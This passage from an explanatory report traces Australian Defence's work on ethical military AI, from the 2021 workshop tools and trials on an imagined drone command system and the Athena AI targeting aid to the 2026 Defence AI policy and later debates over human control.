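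But the draft does not specify the standard the supplier has to meet. The supplier must explain how its software will satisfy the government's legal and ethical requirements, but the only applicable document it lists is "XXXX Australian Defence Framework for Ethical AI". The Xs seem to be a placeholder for a framework that did not yet exist. Devitt and Copeland (2021), in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, confirm that Australia had not adopted an ethics framework specifically for AI in Defence, and argue that it needed a policy defining the requirements. Existing law still applied, but a supplier would have had to plan for ethical requirements that had not yet been written.

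It is also unclear which projects would need a LEAPP. Devitt and colleagues recommend one where the ethical risk is above "a certain threshold", but they do not set the threshold, and the matrix has no scale for rating risk. Elsewhere they describe the LEAPP as a tool for "larger programs", which is a test of size rather than risk. A small company's targeting software could easily raise more serious ethical problems than a large contract for warehouse robots.

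All three tools were still under internal review when Defence released the 2021 report, and the draft LEAPP came with a warning that it was not an official document. That week, iTnews' *Defence considers ethical checklist for AI* reported that Defence's AI projects might soon have to use the checklist.

### A trial on an imagined command system

The first formal trial was nearly over by the time the 2021 report became public. Dianna Gaetjens worked on the trial full-time from 16 November 2020 to 14 February 2021, on secondment to DSTG from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) describe the results in *Case Study*.

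They studied an imagined system for commanding uncrewed vehicles, modelled on Allied IMPACT, a research system that Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States had built together. The operator chooses a task, called a "play" as in American football, such as searching an area or inspecting a point, and the software suggests a vehicle and a plan. Other modules check the plan against policies, explain recommendations and take the operator through nine steps before a weapon is released.

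In a 2018 exercise called Autonomous Warrior, one operator managed 17 uncrewed vehicles this way. Each vehicle usually needs a team of about four, so Gaetjens and colleagues say one person could replace 68 or more. That figure comes from multiplying 17 by 4, not from comparing one operator's performance with that of 68 people doing the same job.

Allied IMPACT was never meant for real operations, so the study described a hypothetical later version designed for them. This version would also monitor the operator's eyes and voice to estimate mental workload. When the workload seemed too high, it would show less information and take over routine tasks.

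The trial used an adapted version of the checklist, but not the matrix or the LEAPP. The team reviewed documents, interviewed experts and watched a demonstration of Allied IMPACT. They then considered the imagined system under each of the twenty topics and wrote seven scenarios about the most serious risks. They relied mainly on the topics, so the study gives better evidence about whether the topics help people find problems than about whether the tools do. Two of the six experts interviewed were Devitt and Shanahan, the study's other authors.

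### What the trial found

The study's main recommendations were that Defence develop an accountability framework for decisions made by or with AI, review the education and training of operators and commanders, and adopt a policy on collecting and using data for AI.

The hardest question about accountability was how much people must know about a machine's recommendation before they can fairly be held responsible for accepting it. In one scenario, a ground robot enters a building, meets nobody, and finds toys and children's books. The system concludes that the people inside are probably children, although soldiers nearby think they are enemy fighters. The system gives no confidence rating, but the commander trusts it and uses tear gas instead of lethal force. The people who run out are fighters, who attack the soldiers and cause casualties. This scenario tests accountability better than the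 familiar example of a machine that attacks civilians, because the commander chose the more cautious option and it still went badly.

A scenario about a cyberattack makes the clearest case for better training. The command system fails while one operator is managing 30 vehicles, which would normally take about 120 people. The operator learned to do the work manually but has not practised for months, and no help is coming soon. A military that uses AI to save staff may therefore have too few people when the AI stops working.

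Data problems can be harder to notice. In another scenario, Defence trains a voice analysis tool mostly on recordings of white men who are native English speakers. The tool underestimates how well other people cope with a heavy workload. Defence assigns many of them to different jobs, and nobody notices the pattern for several years.

Gaetjens and colleagues describe the three recommendations as a response to "critical policy gaps", but say they lacked the resources to examine Defence's existing policies thoroughly and that some might already cover these problems. So although they had identified questions that Defence needed to answer, they had not shown that it lacked answers.

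Their advice to developers was more specific. The fastest or most accurate algorithm may not be the best one for helping a person decide. Hiding information might help a busy operator concentrate, but if something vital were hidden, it would seem unfair to blame the operator for missing it. The same problem arises if the operator can think of a better plan that the software does not offer as a play. The partner countries had also kept some details of their components from one another, which would make faults harder to find and repair.

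### Criticisms of the method

Gaetjens and colleagues thought the method was comprehensive and flexible, but they had several criticisms. The method had no way to rank the twenty topics by relevance, which mattered because one person had to cover them all in the time available. They suggested rating each topic from 1 (little or no risk) to 3 (a serious risk that the team must address before deployment).

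They also wanted definitions of basic terms, including "ethical AI" and "ethical risk", and pointed out that the 2021 report uses "governance" and "accountability" in unusual ways. Under the traceability theme, for example, accountability mainly means keeping proper records rather than answering for decisions. They thought the law theme should cover more than protected symbols, surrender and de-escalation.

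The links between the themes and the tools were also weak. A team could study all five themes and still not know what to write in the checklist. The study proposed three or four questions per topic to help teams complete the checklist, and a guidebook with examples for each tool.

These criticisms are more persuasive than the praise because Devitt was the lead author of the method under review. The proposed ratings could also help set the missing LEAPP threshold. For instance, Defence could require a LEAPP for any project with at least one topic rated 3. Gaetjens and colleagues did not suggest this rule, but it would be simple and would not depend on the size of the contract.

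### An example of the matrix in use

Although the trial did not use the matrix, its last scenario illustrates how the matrix would work. An operator has nystagmus, a condition that makes the eyes move involuntarily, but nobody knows this. The eye tracker treats the movement as inattention, and the system records a slightly higher mental workload than average. Defence later uses these records to help decide on a promotion, which goes to another operator with similar qualifications.

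The entries below are an illustration and do not come from either study.

| Column | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Activity | Use eye tracking to estimate operators' mental workload |
| Ethical issue | Trust, data subjects: a medical condition could lower an operator's score and harm their career |
| Risk to project objectives | Low |
| Actions | Test the tracker on people with eye conditions; let operators see and challenge their scores; keep the scores out of promotion decisions |
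| Timeline | Restrict the use of scores now; finish testing before the first training course |
| Outcome | Similar error rates for people with and without eye conditions; no scores in promotion files |
| Person responsible | Human factors lead for testing; head of personnel policy for the restriction |
| Status | Not started |

The risk is rated "Low" because the system could still achieve all its military objectives even if it caused an operator to miss a promotion. If the team dealt with the highest risks first, it would leave this one until last. The team could justify a higher rating by pointing out that the operator might sue, but it would then be rating the danger to Defence rather than to the operator. A separate column for harm to people would solve the problem.

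Someone would also have to think of the problem before entering it in the matrix. The topics and scenarios are better suited to finding risks, and the matrix helps make sure that someone follows them up.

### Athena AI

The other trial involved a real product, Athena AI, which is software that helps military operators avoid unlawful attacks. It looks for non-combatants, injured people, signs of surrender and protected symbols such as the red cross, and warns the operator not to target them. The idea came partly from Galliott and Scholz's proposal for minimally just AI. Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) describe the project in a short paper with the same main title as the 2021 report.

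The developers began with scenarios from a former military legal officer. Academics, Defence scientists and people from industry reviewed the scenarios, which involved difficult decisions made with limited intelligence. The scenarios helped the developers design the user interface and work out which rules the software needed.

The developers then held workshops with philosophers, lawyers and experts in human factors. They discussed how AI could support international humanitarian law and the military's own rules of engagement, and what this would look like in code. The workshops led to a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months, taking account of the AI's performance, changes in the law and advice from experts in weapons reviews.

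The team used the Data Ethics Canvas, a set of questions from the Open Data Institute, to look for problems with data. For example, the team considered what would happen if the data were biased or the system mislabelled something. It recorded the risks it found in a matrix, with actions, deadlines and the people responsible. At each project milestone, and periodically in between, the team checked whether it had reduced each risk, removed it through a design change or still needed to monitor it.

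Some of this work affected the product. The developers can trace each neural network back to its training data and its results on video not used in its training. Operators can see the AI's confidence ratings and the estimated probability of blast damage. According to the paper, operators need training to interpret the confidence ratings.

Athena AI is a better example of the method in practice than the imagined command system, because its developers had to make design decisions and revisit the same risks over several years. It also shows why size is a poor test for requiring a LEAPP, since a small company made it.

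### How strong is the evidence?

The 2021 report's tools suited Athena AI, but this was not an independent test because the project had helped to shape the report. The project began in 2018 and held its legal and ethical workshops in 2019. Roberson and colleagues say that some of its methods became tools in the report, which also drew on lessons from the project.

Devitt co-wrote the 2021 report and both studies. Jason Scholz of TAS co-wrote the report and the Athena AI paper, and Stephen Bornstein, another co-author of that paper, worked for Athena AI. These connections gave the authors detailed knowledge of the projects, but also reasons to want the method to succeed.

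Neither study measures whether anyone made better decisions. The Athena AI project had made "improved ethical decision making" one of its main performance indicators, but Roberson and colleagues report no results for it. They do say the company's reputation for ethical work helped its business grow. Defence Connect later reported several million dollars in further investment and military orders, in Australia and allied countries. Customers clearly wanted the product, but that does not show that it prevented any unlawful attacks.

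Researchers could test Athena AI directly by giving operators the same targeting scenarios with and without it. They could count how often operators attacked protected people or objects, and how often they wrongly called off a lawful attack. Some scenarios should include a red cross that the software misses, to find out whether operators still look for themselves. Testing the 2021 tools would need a different experiment. One team would review a design with the tools, another would use ordinary risk documents, and outside experts would compare the problems they found.

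In 2022, a DSTG team was studying Athena AI's performance with human operators, and researchers at the University of the Sunshine Coast were using the 2021 report and Australia's military ethics doctrine to develop measures to evaluate it. Roberson and colleagues call the DSTG work independent. DSTG was separate from the company, but it had helped run the workshop and published the 2021 report, so the university was better placed to judge the method.

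### A later toolkit

TAS later produced a Responsible AI for Defence toolkit to identify and manage the legal, regulatory and ethical issues that autonomous systems raise. In a largely promotional Defence Connect article, Glen Schafer, by then the chief executive of TAS, described the toolkit as part of the centre's legacy. Its purpose is close to that of the 2021 tools, though Schafer did not call it their successor. He said TAS had developed the toolkit and other resources because the industry lacked established, suitable requirements for assurance and accreditation. A similar lack had affected the draft LEAPP, which had a placeholder where its ethical framework should have been.

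## From workshop report to Defence policy, 2021 to 2026

### The promised doctrine chapter

A week after the workshop, in August 2019, Computerworld reported that Defence would set out a "clear position" on the ethical use of AI in a dedicated chapter of military doctrine by the end of 2020. Doctrine gives military personnel authoritative guidance but does not have the force of law. A spokesperson said the workshop had produced draft principles and that Defence would make the final decision on them. Companies and other outsiders could suggest ideas but would not help approve the principles.

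The chapter does not seem to have appeared. The obvious place for it was the ADF's 2021 doctrine on military ethics, *ADF Philosophical Doctrine*. Its first five chapters cover the profession of arms, responsibilities for the use of force, ethical theory, ethics in war and the ADF's own military ethics. None is about AI. Devitt and Copeland searched Defence's publications for statements on AI ethics and cite the doctrine only for its general framework for ethical decisions. They are unlikely to have missed a chapter on AI.

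### How Defence presented the report

By February 2021 Defence was promising much less. When it announced the 2021 report, it said the findings would support the "potential development" of policy, doctrine, research and project management (Australian Department of Defence, 2021). It described the contents as suggestions and as a starting point for principles, topics and methods, and it no longer mentioned a deadline or a chapter.

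Senior officials were still positive about the report. Tanya Monro, the Chief Defence Scientist, said work on ethics had to proceed alongside the technology. Air Vice-Marshal Cath Roberts, then head of Air Force Capability, said that using the tools in projects such as the Loyal Wingman, an uncrewed military aircraft, would help Defence explore autonomy. The aircraft flew a pre-programmed route under remote supervision eleven days later, but there seems to be no public record of the tools being tried on it.

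Devitt and Copeland's survey, written in 2021 and later revised, confirms that the 2021 report did not represent the government's views. Devitt led the work on the report, so the survey probably doesn't understate its standing. The navy, army and air force had each published general commitments. The air force made the most specific one, promising to keep evaluating which decisions machines could make and which people had to make. Defence had also promised guidelines on the ethical use of data, but planned to base them on two research codes that contained no guidance on AI for defence. The state of New South Wales, meanwhile, had made ethical risk assessments compulsory for its own AI projects.

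### What became of the organisers

TAS was meant to be temporary. The Australian Department of Defence announced $50 million over seven years when it formed the centre in December 2017. The Defence Science and Technology Group planned for such centres to last five to seven years, with one possible extension of up to three.

Six years after TAS began work in 2018, its chief executive, Glen Schafer, told Defence Connect that the company had delivered 23 projects. They included teams of autonomous vessels for clearing mines and a trial of automation on a former navy patrol boat. Schafer hoped TAS could "continue to play a role", which suggests that its future was uncertain. An undated Queensland Government directory entry, *Trusted Autonomous Systems Limited (TAS)*, shows that the company has dropped "Defence CRC" from its name.

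There seems to have been no public announcement that TAS had closed or been extended. In August 2026 the government set up a Defence Research Centre, which Australian Defence Magazine's *Australia establishes Defence Research Centre* (2026) called the country's first. Like TAS, it brings together Defence, industry and universities. There is no sign that the new centre replaces TAS, despite their confusingly similar names.

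Plan Jericho is still active. Its director told the Australian Department of Defence in 2025 that one of its lines of effort included integrating AI. Cubbage (2025) reported in *Air Force innovation with Responsible AI* that its leaders discussed the ethics of military AI at that year's Avalon airshow. Much of its recent public work involves aircraft. In May 2026 the Australian Department of Defence (2026) described Plan Jericho's prototype of an uncrewed cargo aircraft, based on the Jabiru 400 airframe and intended for the long distances of northern Australia. That July, the air force launched a delivery drone from a Hercules transport aircraft during Exercise Jericho Dawn (Australian Department of Defence, 2026).

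### The 2026 policy

Defence published an AI policy in March 2026, more than five years after the doctrine chapter was due. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) has a 2025 copyright date, but Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026) covered it as a new release on 19 March. The policy filled a gap, because the government's general 2024 AI policy exempts defence and the intelligence agencies, as The Conversation's *Australia’s new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026) points out.

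It applies to the Department of Defence, the ADF and the Australian Submarine Agency, from the first research on a system until its retirement. It has three requirements:

1. **Lawfulness.** Defence must comply with Australian law and its international obligations, including international humanitarian law and human rights law.
2. **Values-based principles.** Defence must follow the five principles below.
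3. **Proportionate controls.** Defence must manage risks with controls that match the likely and potential consequences.

The five principles are:

- **Accountable.** Personnel must use informed judgement and care, and an identifiable official must answer for every outcome.
- **Bias and harm mitigation.** The design must let people detect, correct and reduce unintended bias and harm that they can reasonably anticipate.
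- **Explainable.** People must be able to trace how a system's inputs relate to its outputs.
- **Human-centric.** Defence must consider the planned, likely and potential effects on people.
- **Reliable and secure.** AI must work reliably in well-defined uses, resist interference and have provisions for failure.

The policy is most concrete about the "Accountable Officer", the official who answers for an AI system at its current stage. This person changes as the system moves between stages, such as from acquisition into service, and Defence must document each handover. Before a handover, the outgoing officer must record the system's risks, limitations and controls and explain them to the incoming officer.

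Suppose Defence buys software that finds vehicles in drone video, and tests show that it often misses them at night. The officer in charge of the purchase has to record this and tell the officer who takes over. The second officer cannot later claim not to have known about the problem, and the first remains accountable for the decision to buy the software. An Accountable Officer who delegates the work also remains accountable.

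For weapons, personnel must seek legal advice "at the earliest opportunity" about whether an Article 36 review is necessary and, if so, at what stages. Early advice helps because a legal problem is much cheaper to fix in a design than in a finished weapon.

"Proportionate controls" means that riskier systems need stricter controls, such as more testing, training and reporting. The term is unrelated to the rule of proportionality in international humanitarian law. The policy does not define levels of risk, so, like the draft LEAPP, it leaves open which projects need extra scrutiny.

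### How the policy compares with the workshop's themes

| Theme | Closest match in the policy | Where the policy is stronger | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Accountable; training for users | An identifiable official at every stage, with documented handovers | Suppliers' responsibilities; how much a commander must know |
| Governance | Rules on how people and AI work together; layers of controls | The Accountable Officer must make sure the form of human control is suitable | Advice on confidence scores, workload and relying on AI too much |
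| Trust | Reliable and secure; bias and harm mitigation; human-centric | A duty to consider effects on people | Dependence on foreign suppliers; supply chain security |
| Law | Lawfulness | Compliance is compulsory, with early legal advice on weapons | Using AI to recognise protected symbols or reduce escalation |
| Traceability | Explainable; reviews after incidents | Records of handovers, delegations and accepted risks | What to record about each decision; how affected people can challenge it |

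The policy improves on the 2021 report most in its treatment of responsibility. It requires an answer, for each system, to the workshop's question of who is responsible for AI. Its rule that all officials answer for their own contributions resembles the participants' idea of spreading responsibility across everyone involved, though the rule applies only within Defence. The policy also partly provides the accountability framework that the Allied IMPACT study recommended, but it does not resolve that study's hardest question, which is how much people must know before they can fairly be blamed.

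The human-centric principle also corrects a flaw in the organisers' risk matrix by making officials consider harm to people even when the project is not at risk.

Defence's policy aims to ensure that AI is used lawfully, which is the more urgent need, but it leaves out the workshop's most original idea, that AI might help armed forces behave better.

The policy also has no equivalent of the checklist, the risk matrix or the LEAPP. It sets out what Defence officials must achieve, but not how. Devitt and Copeland had argued that Australia needed both a set of legal and ethical requirements and a practical way to build them into purchasing. The requirements now exist and could fill the gap in the draft LEAPP, but suppliers still have no standard document to complete.

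There is little evidence that the policy resulted from the workshop. The policy's list of related documents omits the 2021 report. The omission might be due to the report's unofficial status, but not to its age, since the list includes the Australian civilian AI principles of 2019. Defence says it developed the five principles with reference to those civilian principles and the government's 2024 policy.

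Some of the policy's wording is closer to that of allies. The Australian policy calls for "informed judgement and care", and a NATO principle quoted on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion website, calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". People who attended the workshop may have carried ideas into the policy, but the resemblance between the two does not prove it, because most sets of military AI principles cover accountability, reliability and bias.

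### From narrow AI to frontier models

The policy explicitly covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In 2019 participants had mostly discussed narrow AI and thought general AI was a long way off. Some forecasters now expect it very soon. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Others still expect it to take much longer, but Defence can no longer assume in its planning that general AI is decades away.

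Including these models was sensible. The Strategist's article on electronic warfare (EW), *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force*, praised the policy as more forward-looking than many allied equivalents, but questioned how the duties of traceability and accountability would work in practice.

The reliability principle raises a similar problem. It requires AI to perform reliably in "well-defined use cases", which suits software with a single task, such as recognising trucks. A general-purpose model can summarise a report, write code and suggest a plan of attack. Defence could approve it for only one of those tasks, but would then need a way to stop officers from using it for the others.

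### Is the policy enough?

The Conversation's article, published on 25 March 2026, welcomed the policy as an important step but said it read "more like a statement of intent". The policy contains little about how the army, navy and air force will carry out its requirements. It relies heavily on testing without explaining how Defence will test systems that may behave unpredictably in combat. It puts the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre in charge of governance, with few details about monitoring, resources or reporting.

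Britain has more formal arrangements than Australia for carrying out its policy. According to The Conversation, each part of the UK Ministry of Defence has an officer for responsible AI, and the ministry published a progress report in 2025. But the article also describes Australia's commitment to Article 36 reviews as unusually firm.

This criticism is largely fair. A short policy can reasonably leave technical details to other documents, but the Australian Department of Defence seems to have published no guidance on carrying this one out. In April 2026 its web page on AI governance offered only the policy itself.

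*From hardware to algorithms* (Veñegas, 2026) summarises an August podcast with Paul Robards, Defence's chief data integration officer, and Andrew Seedhouse, who leads its division for space, intelligence, national security and cyber. They said officers remain personally accountable for all decisions, and that AI should present options officers can trace back to the original data. Defence tests experimental systems on ranges, with physical limiters, and keeps office systems in sandboxes, isolated from other networks, until it has checked them.

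These precautions are sensible and partly address the complaint about testing. But they do not show what a system has to achieve before it leaves the sandbox, or how many systems have failed, so an outsider still cannot tell whether Defence is following its own policy.

The gap matters most to commanders. The Cove describes an Australian officer who receives a target recommendation with a confidence of 0.94 from an ally's AI system. The officer has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal adviser has 30. Neither knows whether to apply the ally's standard for human involvement or an Australian one, because published Australian doctrine, which Defence is still reviewing, does not yet contain a standard for AI recommendations.

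The author proposes that Defence publish a grid of standards covering five phases of targeting, three speeds of operation and three roles for AI. That makes 45 combinations, too many to consult in 90 seconds, so officers would have to learn the relevant ones in training. The simpler suggestions are more immediately useful. A unit could require a second person to approve riskier strikes, or have the operator read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the source of its data before the commander answers. Reading these out would give commanders a routine for handling confidence scores, which had puzzled the workshop's participants, but it would not tell them how far to trust a score of 0.94.

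The Cove also calls for a rule on when Defence must repeat an Article 36 review after a developer updates or replaces the model behind a decision-support system. The policy allows for reviews throughout a system's life but does not specify when a model change requires one. Its duty to seek advice also applies to AI "in a weapon system", so a program that only recommends targets might not be reviewed at all.

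### Disagreement over human control

A disagreement about what human control requires underlies these practical problems. Robards and Seedhouse emphasise that commanders keep the final say. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, who edited the Australian Army's 2026 essay collection *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, doubt that this is enough. They argue that AI can change the "choice architecture" of a decision, meaning which options a commander sees, how the information is presented and how much time there is to think. For example, a commander may choose the best of three options after software has discarded a fourth that would have spared more civilians.

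The editors ask whether operators can remain "something more than morally inert actioning devices" or will merely carry out what a machine recommends. Their concern is persuasive because traceability alone would not solve it. Even a perfect record of the three options a machine presented would not help a commander who never knew there was a fourth.

They also question whether an arms race justifies adopting AI faster with less regulation, since civilians often bear the cost of mistakes. Their contributors look for safeguards at every stage, including procurement, testing and legal review. Rain Liivoja, who was listed as a speaker at the Canberra workshop, writes on the predictability of autonomous weapons, and Damian Copeland, co-author of the 2021 survey, writes on Article 36 reviews. Another contributor, Lieutenant Colonel Adam Hepworth, is an officer in the army, which is publishing this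 debate. He also helped to shape *Responsible by Design*, an international report that, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025), calls for ethical and legal compliance from the earliest stage of development.

Governments also disagree. According to The Cove, 42 states called in September 2025 for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, and Australia was not among them. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves more room for weapons that act without a person approving each strike. The Australian policy adopts neither phrase. It lists several possible arrangements, from direct human oversight to machines working with other machines, and gives the Accountable Officer the job of making sure the right one applies.

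That flexibility is reasonable for a policy that covers both missiles and payroll, but it means AI can be used for any decision as long as the use is lawful and somebody is accountable. The Strategist article *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* argues that Australia should publicly rule out automating certain decisions, as the United States and China have done for the final decision to use nuclear weapons.
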